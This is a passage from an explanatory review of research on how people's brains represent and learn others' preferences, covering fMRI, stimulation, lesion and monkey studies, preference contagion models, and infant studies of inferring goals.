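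A common code for value would produce these results, but so would difficulty, because close choices are hard regardless of who they are for or what they concern. Controlling for response times did not change the main results, but participants had to wait five seconds before answering, which may have hidden differences in how long they needed. Piva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the region compares values or responds to the mental control that close choices require.

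They also compared choices for others with choices for oneself, regardless of value. The front dmPFC, the vmPFC and the TPJ were more active when participants chose for someone with a very different discount rate. No region passed the statistical threshold when the other person shared the participant's attitude to risk. This could be because people put more effort into modelling someone unlike themselves, but the two tasks also differed in what participants were choosing between.

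### Predicting, watching and choosing

Other studies have found other people's values in the dmPFC, including the slot-machine experiment with hidden food prizes, where activity there tracked agent-referential value. Whether such results conflict with a vmPFC signal for other people's values depends on what the participant was doing at the time:

| What the person is doing | Whose values | Predicted site if regions separate self from other | Predicted site if regions separate executed from modelled | Site found |
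|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself (Nicolle and colleagues) | Partner's | dmPFC | dmPFC | Front dmPFC |
| Watching someone play food machines | Player's | dmPFC | dmPFC | Front dmPFC |
| Choosing for a partner (Nicolle and colleagues) | Partner's | dmPFC | vmPFC | vmPFC |
| Choosing for a partner (Nicolle and colleagues) | One's own | vmPFC | dmPFC | Front dmPFC |
| Buying DVDs for someone else (Janowski and colleagues) | Partly the recipient's | dmPFC | vmPFC | vmPFC |

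Both accounts predict the first two results, so experiments in which people only watch or think about someone else cannot distinguish between them. The other three results favour the account that separates executed from modelled choices.

Prediction tasks are a mixed case. In the RIKEN experiment, subjects earned money for correctly guessing someone else's choice, so the other person's values guided the subject's own action. Under the executed-choice account, we would expect a vmPFC signal, and the researchers found the sRPE there. But the account concerns the values people compare when choosing, so it needs an extra assumption to cover the errors they learn from.

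Ma and colleagues separated the two steps by having participants predict another person's choice before making their own. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference in value between the participant's chosen and unchosen options, whether participants decided alone or had to allow for someone else. The amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, was active when participants predicted the other person's choice.

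People can also still predict others' choices after damage to the medial prefrontal cortex. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) asked people to learn the choices of two others, one more impatient than themselves and one more patient. The 33 patients with medial prefrontal damage were right 79% of the time about the impatient person and 80% about the patient one. Seventeen patients with damage elsewhere scored 78% and 80%, and 71 healthy people scored 81% and 85%. The small deficit relative to healthy people was therefore not specific to medial prefrontal damage. The medial prefrontal patients had damage in different parts of the region, and the remaining tissue may have been enough for prediction. No one in the study chose on another person's behalf, so it doesn't show whether the vmPFC is necessary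 for doing so.

The executed-choice account still conflicts with research on prosocial learning, in which people learn which options bring rewards to someone else. This research, as Piva and colleagues describe it, found a gradient in the medial prefrontal cortex, from signals for the learner's own rewards at the bottom to signals for the other person's rewards at the top, even though the learner executed the choices in both cases. In more prosocial people, the signals for others' rewards were lower, closer to those for their own. The position of the signal may therefore depend partly on how much the chooser cares about the recipient. Nicolle and colleagues varied whose tastes should guide the choice, but not how much the subject cared about the partner.

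## Do our own preferences and our models of others change each other?

Experiments have found that people's own preferences affect their predictions of what others prefer, and that learning about others' preferences can change their own. For example, a cautious person might overestimate how cautious other people are, and someone who has spent an hour predicting a reckless friend's choices might take a few more risks herself. These effects are not surprising, since the brain seems to use many of the same mechanisms to track both people's preferences when one chooses for the other. Researchers disagree about why people's own preferences change.

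### Predicting others from one's own tastes

If people predict others by running their own decision process, biasing that process should bias their predictions. Stuchlý and colleagues tested this online. Participants chose between a sure gain of 15 or 25 points and a gamble on a larger gain. For the first 104 choices, one group saw mostly attractive gambles and the other mostly unattractive ones. Both groups then faced the same middling gambles, which should look poor to people used to good ones. The group that had seen mostly unattractive gambles should therefore gamble more often.

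In a control experiment, participants made the second set of choices for themselves. In another, they predicted the choices of "an average, typical person". In the last, they predicted the choices of two fictional people in turn. One would bet a day's income on a sporting event, often drove too fast and put 5% of their income into volatile stocks. The other avoided such bets, kept to the speed limit and put the 5% into a savings account. Participants received no feedback on these predictions.

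The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics. A positive gap means the group used to bad gambles gambled more. The last column gives each group's correlation between how often people gambled for themselves in the first stage and how often they gambled in the second, with the group used to good gambles listed first.

| Second-stage choices | People | Gap between groups | Correlation with own earlier choices |
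|---|---|---|---|
| For oneself | 266 | 0.22 (p = 0.08) | 0.78, 0.70 |
| Predicting an average person | 266 | 0.45 | 0.24, 0.29 |
| Predicting a cautious person | 199 | 0.59 | 0.42, 0.29 |
| Predicting a risk-seeker | 199 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.09, 0.01 |

The bias was weaker when people chose for themselves than when they predicted someone else's choices, which seems odd if people use the same process for both. The researchers' model of choices and response times suggests an explanation. Seeing bad gambles made later gambles look better, but it also left people in the habit of picking the safe option, which counteracted the bias. Participants carried less of this habit over into their predictions.

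Stuchlý and colleagues had not expected the risk-seeker to be an exception. Most participants were risk-averse, and earlier studies suggest that people simulate others more when those others resemble them. But in an exploratory analysis, the researchers found little evidence that more cautious participants relied more on their own tastes when predicting the cautious person. They suggest that participants may have found the risk-seeker hard to imagine, but they could not check this because they did not ask how similar or how difficult each person seemed.

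Another possibility is that participants expected the risk-seeker to accept most gambles, so their own view of any particular gamble would matter little. They did not ignore the offers completely, because a model that assumed they did fitted worse. The evidence that they stopped using their own valuation is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the estimated difference in risk valuation between the groups is −0.34 to 0.33 for the risk-seeker, which overlaps the interval of 0.09 to 0.50 for the cautious person.

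The first stage might also have changed how participants read the numbers on the screen. Someone who sees a 50% chance as worse than it is would mispredict everybody, even if they used a theory of how people behave. That should have biased predictions for the risk-seeker too, so if the risk-seeker is a real exception, this strengthens the case that participants were simulating the other two people.

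In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) asked 31 hungry people to bid for snacks and then learn which snack a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times, and the feedback was correct 80% of the time. Participants made more mistakes when the partner's taste differed from their own, even in the last ten presentations, when learning had levelled off. This is stronger evidence that people's own tastes affect how they learn about others than a correlation between their tastes and their predictions would have been.

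A second group of 30 did the same task, but the researchers told them only that they were learning correct answers. They made the same kind of mistake, even though they didn't know there was a person to simulate. The groups differed mainly the first time they saw each pair, before any feedback. Those who knew they were predicting a person did better, apparently because they also considered which snacks are popular.

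In Tarantola and colleagues' best model, a person's own taste has two effects. The first is to give her a starting guess about what her partner chose. Suppose a participant who loves crisps begins 70% sure that her partner chose them over an apple. If the feedback points to the apple, Bayes' rule lowers this to 37%, and the same feedback again lowers it to 13%. A starting guess that fades so quickly cannot explain mistakes after 20 presentations. The second effect is a bias towards her own favourite when she chooses, which persists however much she has learned, so careless errors tend to be in its favour.

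In simulations with the participants' real tastes, learners with both influences were right 0.69 percentage points more often than neutral learners. The best strategy that used only a starting guess was 7.2 points ahead on the first presentation, but its lead almost disappeared by the time learning levelled off. These gains depend on people having similar tastes. When the researchers generated the partners' preferences at random, learners who relied on their own tastes did worse than neutral ones.

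### How learning about someone changes one's own choices

In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) studied the opposite influence using choices between money now and more money later. Twenty-seven people made 100 choices for themselves. They then predicted a partner's choices, with feedback, until they were right 85% of the time or had done 60 trials. After that, they alternated between choosing for themselves and for the partner. Participants thought the partner was a person in the next room, but it was a computer simulation whose discount rate differed from their own by one log unit.

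Participants' own discount rates moved towards the partner's. Based on the test statistics, the average shift was about 0.65 times the standard deviation of the shifts across people, a moderate effect. Participants' estimates of the partner's preferences did not move reliably towards their own preferences.

To check whether participants had simply fallen into the habit of making patient or impatient choices, the researchers gave people the same offers as dots on a graph and asked them to learn which side of an invisible line each dot fell on. The stimuli and button presses were the same, but participants didn't need to work out what an offer was worth to anyone. Their discount rates did not shift significantly. With about 25 people, the test could have missed a small shift, but repeating choices does not seem to account for the whole effect.

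A second experiment scanned 27 people and used repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less when something engages them twice in a row. If valuing an offer for a partner produces a weaker response right after valuing one for oneself, the two valuations probably use overlapping groups of neurons. Participants learned one partner's preferences before the scan and a second partner's during it. Between choices, they rated how happy they or one of the partners would be with a single offer.

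Garvert and colleagues found that the overlap between neural representations of value for self and a new partner in the medial prefrontal cortex grew more between the first and last blocks than the overlap for self and a familiar partner. The overlap should grow as the two people's tastes converge if the neurons represent value regardless of whose it is. It should shrink with learning if people start by using their own valuation as a stand-in for the partner's and gradually build a separate one. People whose overlap grew more also shifted their own discount rate more (r = 0.54).

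Garvert and colleagues also measured surprise at a partner's choice against what the *participant* would have chosen, much like Burke and colleagues' action error. People whose striatum responded more strongly to this surprise shifted more towards the new partner (r = 0.50). When they instead measured surprise against the participant's prediction of the partner's choice, as in the sAPE, no region tracked it significantly. They propose that disagreement with the partner alters neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, and that this changes the participant's own taste. Their mediation analysis fits this sequence, but it rests on correlations across fewer than 30 people, and the striatal signal was not significant after correction for a whole-brain search.

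Attitudes to risk shift similarly. In the 2016 experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, 24 people chose between a sure $10 and a gamble with a possibly higher payoff. On other trials they watched a peer make such choices, or predicted the peer's choice and could win cash for being right. The peer was in fact an algorithm. Participants gambled more for themselves after observing a risk-seeking peer and less after observing a cautious one. They never saw the gambles' outcomes, so they could not have learned from the peer's winnings that gambling paid.

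The brain scans suggested that the shift was specific to risk. Activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, tracked the riskiness of a gamble, and this response changed along with people's choices. The representation of average payoff did not change. For example, a 50% chance of $24 has an average payoff of $12 and a standard deviation of $12. Someone who subtracts 25 cents of value for each dollar of standard deviation values it at $9 and takes the sure $10. If watching a bold peer reduces that penalty to 10 cents, they value the gamble at $10.80 and accept it, although its average payoff is still $12. Activity in the dlPFC tracked updates to beliefs about the peer's attitude to risk, and people with stronger coupling between the dlPFC and the caudate were more susceptible to the peer's influence.

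Participants had to predict the peer's choices as well as observe them, so they had a reason to study what the peer preferred. Caltech, where the researchers worked, described the effect as happening "through passively observing" others, but Garvert and colleagues' dot experiment suggests that studying the peer's preferences may matter.

### Catching a taste or learning what to want

Shifts like these could be a side effect of using some of the same neurons to value rewards for oneself and for others. On this account, which fits Garvert and colleagues' results, working out what a delayed reward is worth to someone else adjusts those neurons. The person doesn't decide to change, and the change needn't be useful. The word "contagion" suggests this account, although researchers also use it just to name the effect.

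Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, propose that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat other people's as evidence. Someone who has never thought hard about how long to wait for money may reasonably take notice of how long similar people wait. Their model works with the natural logarithm of the discount rate:

new taste = own taste + w × (other's taste − own taste)

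w = S / (S + 2R + O)

S is the variance of the person's beliefs about their own taste, O is the variance of their beliefs about the other person's taste, and R is the variance of tastes in a group that they think includes both of them. R counts twice because each person may differ from the group's average. The result is a precision-weighted average, with each piece of information weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its variance.

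Suppose someone's discount rate is 0.01 per day, so £80 in 100 days is worth £40 to her today. Her partner's rate is 0.1, which makes the same offer worth about £7 to him. The logarithms of the two rates are about −4.6 and −2.3. Let S and R both be 1, and suppose she has learned the partner's taste exactly, so that O is 0. Her own taste then has a precision of 1 and the evidence from the partner has a precision of 1/2:

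new taste = [(1 × −4.6) + (0.5 × −2.3)] / 1.5 = −3.83

This is a discount rate of about 0.022, so the £80 is now worth about £25 to her. She has closed a third of the gap. Other values of S and R give different shifts:

| Uncertainty about own taste (S) | Spread of tastes in the group (R) | Share of the gap closed | Value today of £80 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 11% | £35 |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | £25 |
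| 4 | 1 | 67% | £14 |
| 1 | 4 | 11% | £35 |

People should therefore barely change their preferences if they are sure of them, or if they think the other person's tastes have little to do with their own. The values that Moutoussis and colleagues fitted to their participants put the typical person close to the second row.

The same reasoning also predicts that an observer's own taste will influence her model of the other person. When she estimates the other person's taste, the weight on her own is O / (O + 2R + S). If S and R are 1 and she has seen only a few of the other person's choices, so that O is 4, her estimate lies 57% of the way from what those choices suggest to her own taste. Once she has seen enough choices for O to drop to 0.1, it lies only 3% of the way. This early reliance on her own taste fits the starting guess in the snack experiment, but the model doesn't explain the lean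 toward people's own tastes that remained after learning had levelled off.

Moutoussis and colleagues tested the model on 738 people aged 14 to 24. The simulated partner's discount rate was either ten times or one tenth of the participant's own. Participants knew they would actually receive the outcome of one of their own choices, so answering to please the experimenter could have cost them money. The vast majority shifted their discount rates towards the partner's without going past it.

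The model also gives a different explanation of why people choose inconsistently. In the softmax, a person has a fixed taste and sometimes fails to follow it. In Moutoussis and colleagues' version, the person draws a discount rate from a range of possible rates on each choice and follows it exactly, so inconsistency reflects an unsettled taste. For 64% of participants, this version better fitted the choices they made before they met the partner. Its average advantage was only about 0.5 units of log-likelihood per person, so it is hard to tell from one person's choices which explanation is right. An observer who assumes the softmax may therefore treat real uncertainty about what to want as error.

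As the model predicts, people who were less certain of their own taste shifted more (partial r = 0.61), and people with a higher fitted R shifted less (partial r = −0.56). The second result is weak evidence because the researchers had no independent measure of R. They estimated it from all of a participant's choices, including those that revealed the shift, so a person who barely shifted would tend to get a high R. The uncertainty result is stronger evidence because that estimate also reflects how inconsistent a participant's choices were before the learning phase. Older participants were slightly more certain of their tastes and shifted slightly less, but age explained little of the variation.

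Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, also address how people's attitudes come to align. Stuchlý and colleagues cite them for the finding that people's predictions about someone else often remain biased by their own preferences, even after they have learned that person's.

### What the rival explanations leave out

When Garvert and colleagues told participants that they were choosing for a computer agent, the participants' own discount rates still shifted. The test statistics imply an effect of about 0.81 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the supposed human, though with fewer than 25 people in each analysis the difference could be chance. The shift is hard to explain if people treat others' tastes as evidence, because it is unclear why a computer's impatience should tell people how long they themselves would like to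 wait. That account predicts a smaller shift for the computer, unless participants assumed that the programmers had modelled it on real people. The shared-machinery account requires only that participants worked out values using the computer's discount rate.

The link with uncertainty is the main support for the evidence account, but it does not rule out contagion, because unsettled tastes may be easier to change. A better test would vary how relevant the partner seems while keeping the choices the same, for instance by describing one partner as a member of the participant's own group and another as an outsider. Moutoussis and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

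Neither account, in its simplest form, explains why people's preferences shift more readily in some directions than in others. Moutoussis and colleagues found a slight overall bias towards patience. *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* reports a similar pattern in two neurotypical samples. Both samples shifted significantly towards patient people (effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.37), but only the first shifted significantly towards impulsive people (0.31, against 0.13 in the second).

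For risk, *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* found that participants moved more towards cautious people than towards risk-seekers. It found no reliable asymmetry for ambiguity, where people don't know the odds. It proposes that people have a conservative bias, giving more weight to others' cautious choices. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that people may see themselves as more like patient people, perhaps because impatience carries a stigma, but say that practice or a drift back towards the average could also explain the bias towards patience.

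### Keeping the two apart

If the same neurons value offers for oneself and for others, the brain needs a way to keep the two sets of values apart. Garvert and colleagues suggest that some groups of neurons favour quick rewards and others favour waiting, and that each person's preferences correspond to a different set of weights over these groups. Learning about one person could then change the weights for another. This would also explain why participants in the scanner shifted their estimate of the familiar partner's preferences towards those of the new partner.

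The swap that Nicolle and colleagues found suggests that values are also separated by region, with the values guiding the current choice in the vmPFC and the other person's values, whichever person that is, in the front of the dmPFC. This is compatible with separation between neurons within a region, because it concerns which region holds a set of values at a given moment. Garvert and colleagues' participants rated offers for one named person at a time, so that person's values always guided the answer.

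People can also let someone else's tastes influence their choices without adopting those tastes. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, participants first gambled alone, then learned to predict the choices of a cautious partner and a risk-seeking one. They then gambled again, sometimes after being told that one of the partners would observe their choice. The study's hypothesis was that people take more risks when observed because they believe that others prefer riskier choices than they do. In its model, what participants have learned about a partner shapes their own choices when they are observed. An experiment that tests people only while others watch could therefore lead researchers to mistake this influence for a change in taste.

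### How long the shifts last

These experiments provide little evidence about whether the shifts last. Garvert and colleagues and Moutoussis and colleagues measured participants' tastes again within the same session, sometimes only minutes after they had chosen for the partner. In Garvert and colleagues' scanning experiment, participants' discount rates shifted first towards the familiar partner's and then towards the new partner's, which lay on the opposite side of their original rate. Since a second partner could move participants' tastes back so quickly, the shifts may not outlast the experiment.

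## How strong is the evidence from the brain?

Garvert and colleagues explain why tastes shift with a claim about neurons, which they inferred from changes in blood oxygenation. Most evidence on how the brain represents other people's choices also comes from matching that signal to a quantity from a model, such as the sRPE. A reliable match shows that a region's activity carries information related to the quantity, but not which of several similar quantities the region computes or whether the person's behaviour depends on that region.

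### Similar quantities, pooled neurons

Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out what happens when researchers search for the wrong quantity. Suppose a region's activity really follows one series of numbers and the model supplies a slightly different series. If the researchers scale both to the same variance, then on average

estimated effect = true effect × ρ

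where ρ is the correlation between the two series. When the signal is weak compared with the noise, as it usually is in fMRI, the t statistic shrinks by about the same factor.

Wilson and Niv's equations imply that, in a long task where the odds of reward never change, the prediction errors of a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 correlate at 0.92 with those of a learner with a rate of 0.5. A brain region that gave t = 5 with the right learning rate would still give about 4.6 with the wrong one. Value estimates correlate less closely (ρ = 0.69), but t would still be about 3.4. Wilson and Niv also reanalysed two published datasets of 16 people each, using learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and found that even large errors in the learning rate barely changed the results. However, *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* argues that fitting does matter in computational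 psychiatry, which uses such models to study mental disorders.

This lets researchers locate a prediction error without knowing the exact learning rate, but it also makes a good match weak evidence for one model over another. With a learning rate of 0.2, the reward correlates at 0.95 with the reward prediction error, so researchers could easily mistake a region that responds only to rewards for one that computes errors. Suzuki and colleagues guarded against this by testing the two parts of the sRPE separately. The same caution applies to Collette and colleagues' use of dmPFC activity to favour inverse RL over a model of each machine's popularity.

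Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, scanned 25 people who were learning how well various advisers predicted the price of an asset. They looked for brain activity that tracked the size of the prediction error, whether positive or negative. In their data, this size correlated at 0.98 with surprise, a measure of how improbable an event was, so the scans could not show whether a region was revising beliefs about an adviser or just responding to an unexpected event.

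A second difficulty is that each voxel, the smallest block of tissue that a scan distinguishes, is usually two or three millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If some of them respond to an adviser's successes and others to failures, the voxel may seem to respond equally to both. Boorman and colleagues acknowledge that neurons with different roles may lie too close together for fMRI to separate.

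Pooling also complicates comparisons between self and other. A voxel will respond to both people's choices whether each of its neurons responds to both or some respond to one person's and some to the other's. To address this problem, Garvert and colleagues used repetition suppression, and Piva and colleagues trained classifiers on patterns of activity. Both methods reveal more about the underlying code than overlapping maps do, but researchers still have to rule out other explanations, such as the difficulty of the choice.

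### Checking the models and repeating the experiments

Because brain scans don't distinguish well between models, researchers have to choose among them mostly by behaviour. They can use model recovery to check whether the behaviour in their task is informative enough. They generate artificial choices from each candidate model, fit all the models to each artificial dataset, and count how often the model that produced the data fits best. If inverse RL often fits an imitation model's data best, then finding that it also fits real participants best is only weak evidence that they use it. Collette and colleagues' models mostly passed this check.

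Model recovery tests only the models that researchers include. Charpentier and colleagues' registered models did not include a fixed mix of copying and goal inference, so a recovery test on them could not have shown whether that mix explains people's choices just as well.

Repeating the experiment with new people also guards against chance results. When researchers test several models against thousands of voxels, some matches will be due to chance. Registering the models, regions and tests in advance prevents researchers from adjusting them to suit the new data. Charpentier and colleagues found a signal for the reliability of imitation in their first sample, but it did not replicate in their second.

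Few of the main imaging studies have had such a test:

| Study | People analysed | Who the "other" was | Has anyone repeated the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues (2010) | 21 | A computer, presented as a player whom participants had met | Suzuki and colleagues found a similar vmPFC signal in a different task |
| Suzuki and colleagues (2012) | 36 | An algorithm, presented as an earlier participant | Later work supports reward errors in the vmPFC, but sites for action errors vary |
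| Nicolle and colleagues (2012) | 19 | A real partner | Partly: Piva and colleagues found modelled values elsewhere in the dmPFC |
| Boorman and colleagues (2013) | 25 | People and algorithms, both with preset accuracy | No second sample in the study |
| Collette and colleagues (2017) | 43 | Algorithms, presented as two men on live video | No second sample in the study |
| Charpentier and colleagues (2019) | 30, then 30 | A player on video who always chose correctly | Registered replication, successful for emulation but not for imitation |
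| Piva and colleagues (2019) | 20 for delay, 21 for risk | A real participant for delay, a fictional person for risk | Similar signals in both tasks, though ten people did both |

Using algorithms as stand-ins for people lets researchers know exactly what the "other" values and how reliably it follows those values. With a real partner, they have to estimate both from the partner's choices. However, participants may not believe that the algorithm is a person, and those who don't may treat the task as a puzzle about patterns.

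### Neurons that predict a partner's choice

Recordings from single neurons avoid the problem of pooling. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners*, Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2019) recorded 205 neurons in the amygdala while two monkeys faced each other over a touch screen and took turns choosing between pictures. Each monkey had its own set of pictures, and some pictures brought rewards more often than others. The researchers later swapped the sets, so each monkey could use what it had learned by watching its partner. After the swap, the monkeys found the better picture in fewer trials than when they had first learned from experience.

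Of the 205 neurons, 127 tracked the value of particular pictures. Forty-six did so for the partner's pictures before the recorded monkey had received any reward from them. The neurons seemed to encode the partner's values and the monkey's own values in a similar way, since a classifier trained to decode the partner's values before the swap could also decode the recorded monkey's own values afterwards.

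By contrast, mostly separate neurons signalled the two animals' choices. Before the partner acted, 31 neurons signalled which picture it would choose, and 37 others signalled the recorded monkey's own choices. Only nine did both. The two groups lay close together, so an fMRI scan would probably have shown one region responding to both animals' choices.

Grabenhorst and colleagues argue that the neurons simulated the partner's decision. The values of the two pictures pushed activity in opposite directions, as expected if the neurons were comparing them. The choice signals were also stronger when one picture was clearly better, and 22 neurons tracked value first and then the partner's coming choice. The monkeys almost never tried to act on their partner's turn, so the researchers think it unlikely that the recorded monkey was mistakenly preparing its own choice.

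This finding seems to fit the weak version of the direct-recruitment hypothesis for choices, with a similar process running in mostly separate neurons, and to come closer to the strong version for values. But it is limited evidence about preferences, because both monkeys wanted rewards and were learning which pictures supplied them. A monkey could do well without working out whether its partner liked different things.

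The recordings are still correlational, since the researchers did not change the neurons' activity. In sessions where they could read the partner's choices more accurately from the neurons, the recorded monkey learned better after the swap. But closer attention might have both made the signals clearer and improved the monkey's performance. The researchers could also read the partner's choices more accurately in sessions where the monkey spent longer looking at those choices.

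### Changing the brain's activity

Researchers can test whether behaviour depends on a brain region by disrupting that region. A common method, continuous theta burst stimulation, applies rapid magnetic pulses through the skull, which lowers the excitability of the cortex beneath for up to about half an hour.

Hill and colleagues (2017), in *A causal account of the brain network computations underlying strategic social behavior*, used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right TPJ before people played a competitive game. Players in such games have to work out how their own moves will change their opponent's strategy. Disrupting the TPJ reduced the signs of this reasoning in both behaviour and brain activity, and weakened the TPJ's links with upper and lower parts of the medial prefrontal cortex. This is good evidence that the TPJ helps people reason about an opponent, but weaker evidence that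 it helps them learn preferences, because a player in a competitive game generally knows that the opponent wants to win.

Results from other kinds of stimulation are mixed. *No Change in Social Decision-Making Following Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reports that a weak electrical current over the right TPJ did not change people's social decisions. In *Online HD-tRNS Over the Right Temporoparietal Junction Modulates Social Inference*, electrical noise over the same area did not affect how people coordinated their movements with a virtual partner, but they gradually came to see a secretly competitive partner as less cooperative and less human.

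Wittmann, Kolling and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Other Mergence in the Frontal Cortex during Cooperation and Competition*, found that people mix up their own performance with other people's. Someone who has been doing well at a game tends to overrate a teammate and underrate a competitor. People who did this more had stronger signals in the dmPFC. The region might cause the mixing, or it might work harder to prevent it in people who are prone to it. Stimulating the dmPFC has helped to decide between these two explanations.

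The dmPFC seems to help people keep their judgments of themselves and others separate, rather than cause the mixing. Wittmann, Trudel and colleagues (2021), in *Causal manipulation of self-other mergence in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex*, stimulated the front of the dmPFC in 28 people and the top of the head, as a control site, in another 28. Each person also completed a session without stimulation. Disrupting the dmPFC weakened the signal there and *increased* the influence of people's own performance on their ratings of others (p = 0.016), whereas that influence should have fallen if the region caused the mixing. The change was also larger than in the control group (p = 0.012).

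The stimulation site was 44 mm forward of the zero point on the brain atlas, within the range where Nicolle and colleagues found modelled values. The experiment concerned ability, and nobody in it had to learn what another player liked, so it does not show whether this area also keeps two people's preferences apart. The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete, because people in the stimulated group whose neural signal changed more did not show reliably larger changes in behaviour (r = −0.21, p = 0.30). Stimulation also had no average effect in the other direction, on how far other players' performance influenced people's ratings of themselves.

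In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) used an electrical current intended to excite the dmPFC. The stimulation made people less confident in their own judgments but did not affect how they reasoned about other minds. This may not contradict the 2021 result, because the stimulation was meant to have the opposite effect to that in the 2021 study, and the tasks differed.

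Studies of brain damage test more strictly whether a region is necessary. Su and colleagues found that patients with medial prefrontal damage could still predict other people's choices, so much of the activity found there during prediction may not be essential to it. Damage to the vmPFC does, however, impair learning from other people's outcomes. Grabenhorst and colleagues cite work showing that amygdala damage severely impairs primates' social behaviour, but social behaviour includes far more than predicting a partner's choices.

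### Are the signals social?

Even if a region is necessary for learning about people, it may play the same role in learning about anything that behaves predictably. Most of the experiments in the table cannot test this because they had no comparable non-human agent, but Boorman and colleagues included one.

Their subjects bet for or against advisers who predicted whether an asset would rise or fall. Some advisers were people, shown as faces, and others were algorithms, shown as abstract patterns. Subjects won a dollar for each correct bet and lost one for each wrong bet. Each adviser had a fixed chance of being right, between 30% and 70%. The human predictions came from real people, but the researchers had told those people in advance what to choose so that the humans and algorithms were equally accurate.

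Subjects changed their opinion of an adviser twice on each trial, although the advisers' accuracy was fixed and they only needed to count how often each had been right. If a subject expected a rise and the adviser predicted one, her opinion of the adviser went up at once, then changed again when she saw the price. Activity in the right TPJ and the dmPFC, among other areas, tracked the size of the error when the adviser's prediction appeared. Activity in the right dlPFC tracked the size of the error when the result came in. Activity in these regions did not differ reliably between human advisers and algorithms, nor did activity in the regions that tracked subjects' estimates of the advisers' skill.

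Subjects did treat human advisers and algorithms differently in one way. When an adviser's prediction matched what subjects expected, they gave people more credit than algorithms for being right and less blame for being wrong. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, on the outer underside of the frontal lobe, reflected this difference. Boorman and colleagues suspect that subjects saw the human advisers as more like themselves.

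The lack of a difference elsewhere is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 25 people, a true difference of half a standard deviation would reach p < 0.05 in only about two-thirds of experiments, and less often under the stricter thresholds for whole-brain searches. Like the people, the algorithms made predictions, so subjects may have thought of them as having something like a mind. A comparison with a coin or a weather gauge might have given a different result.

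Other experiments do find differences. In *A Neural Mechanism of Strategic Social Choice under Sanction-Induced Norm Compliance*, Makwana, Grön and colleagues (2015) had people make choices for which a partner could punish them. Connectivity between the TPJ and the vmPFC increased when the partner was human but not when it was a computer. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* reviews a poker experiment in which the TPJ carried distinctive information about decisions against human opponents. It also describes work in which several regions responded more to cooperative people who chose freely than to people who followed a preset sequence. That result suggests that these regions respond to whether a partner seems to be making decisions, not just whether the partner is human.

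These results can be consistent with Boorman and colleagues' if the experiments measured different things. A region may be more active overall when the opponent is human, yet its activity may rise by the same amount for each unit of prediction error in both cases. Opponents in a game also respond to the player's moves, whereas the advisers predicted a price that the subject could not affect. People may use extra processes when they think someone is reasoning about them.

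Lockwood, Apps and Chang (2020), in *Is there a 'social' brain?*, address the question using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computation a system carries out and the physical parts that do it. Two groups of neurons could apply the same learning rule, one to people and the other to objects. The choice neurons in the monkeys' amygdala seem to be split in a similar way, with some handling the monkey's own choices and others its partner's. It is also possible that the same neurons handle both people and objects, even though the person reasons differently about each.

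If the machinery is general-purpose, activity in the vmPFC or TPJ is not evidence of a special faculty for reading people's values. The brain could still infer someone's hidden rewards from their choices, using the same mechanisms it uses to learn about slot machines. Using algorithms as stand-ins for people would then matter less for where the signals appear. It could still affect what participants conclude, because Boorman and colleagues' subjects judged equally accurate advisers differently depending on whether they believed them to be people.

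## What do infants and young children infer from other people's choices?

Most of the people in these experiments were adults, who had spent decades learning what others want and how they try to get it. Studies of children can show how early people begin to infer preferences and what evidence they need. Infants cannot describe their thoughts or play for points, so researchers measure how long they look at an event or ask them to hand something over.

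### A hand reaching for a toy

In an experiment published in 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward had infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions. The hand now either reached for the same toy in its new place or moved exactly as before, which took it to the other toy. An infant who had registered only the movement should have found the new path more surprising. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* reports that nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the other toy, as did five-month-olds, though the effect was weaker. Infants did not look longer when a non-human grasping device reached for the other toy.

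Infants look less and less at an event that keeps repeating, which psychologists call habituation. If they then look longer at one of two new events, they must be able to tell the two apart. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that researchers usually also take the longer look as a sign that the event violated an expectation. This is a reasonable reading of Woodward's result, because both test events contained something new and infants looked longer when the toy changed than when the path changed.

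But a longer look doesn't always mean surprise. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (2021), infants saw rabbits open different boxes in search of a toy. They looked slightly longer at the rabbit whose choice fitted its belief about where the toy was (58% of the time when the belief was true, 57% when it was false). A researcher who assumes that infants look longer at surprising events would wrongly conclude that they expected the other choice, so it matters whether researchers commit to a predicted direction before they collect the data.

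Eye movements are another measure, because an infant who looks at a toy before the hand gets there is predicting the reach. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (2024) reports that infants start doing this at about seven months for a human hand and a few months later for a mechanical claw. Seven months is later than the earliest looking-time effects, and the two measures do not always agree even in the same infants.

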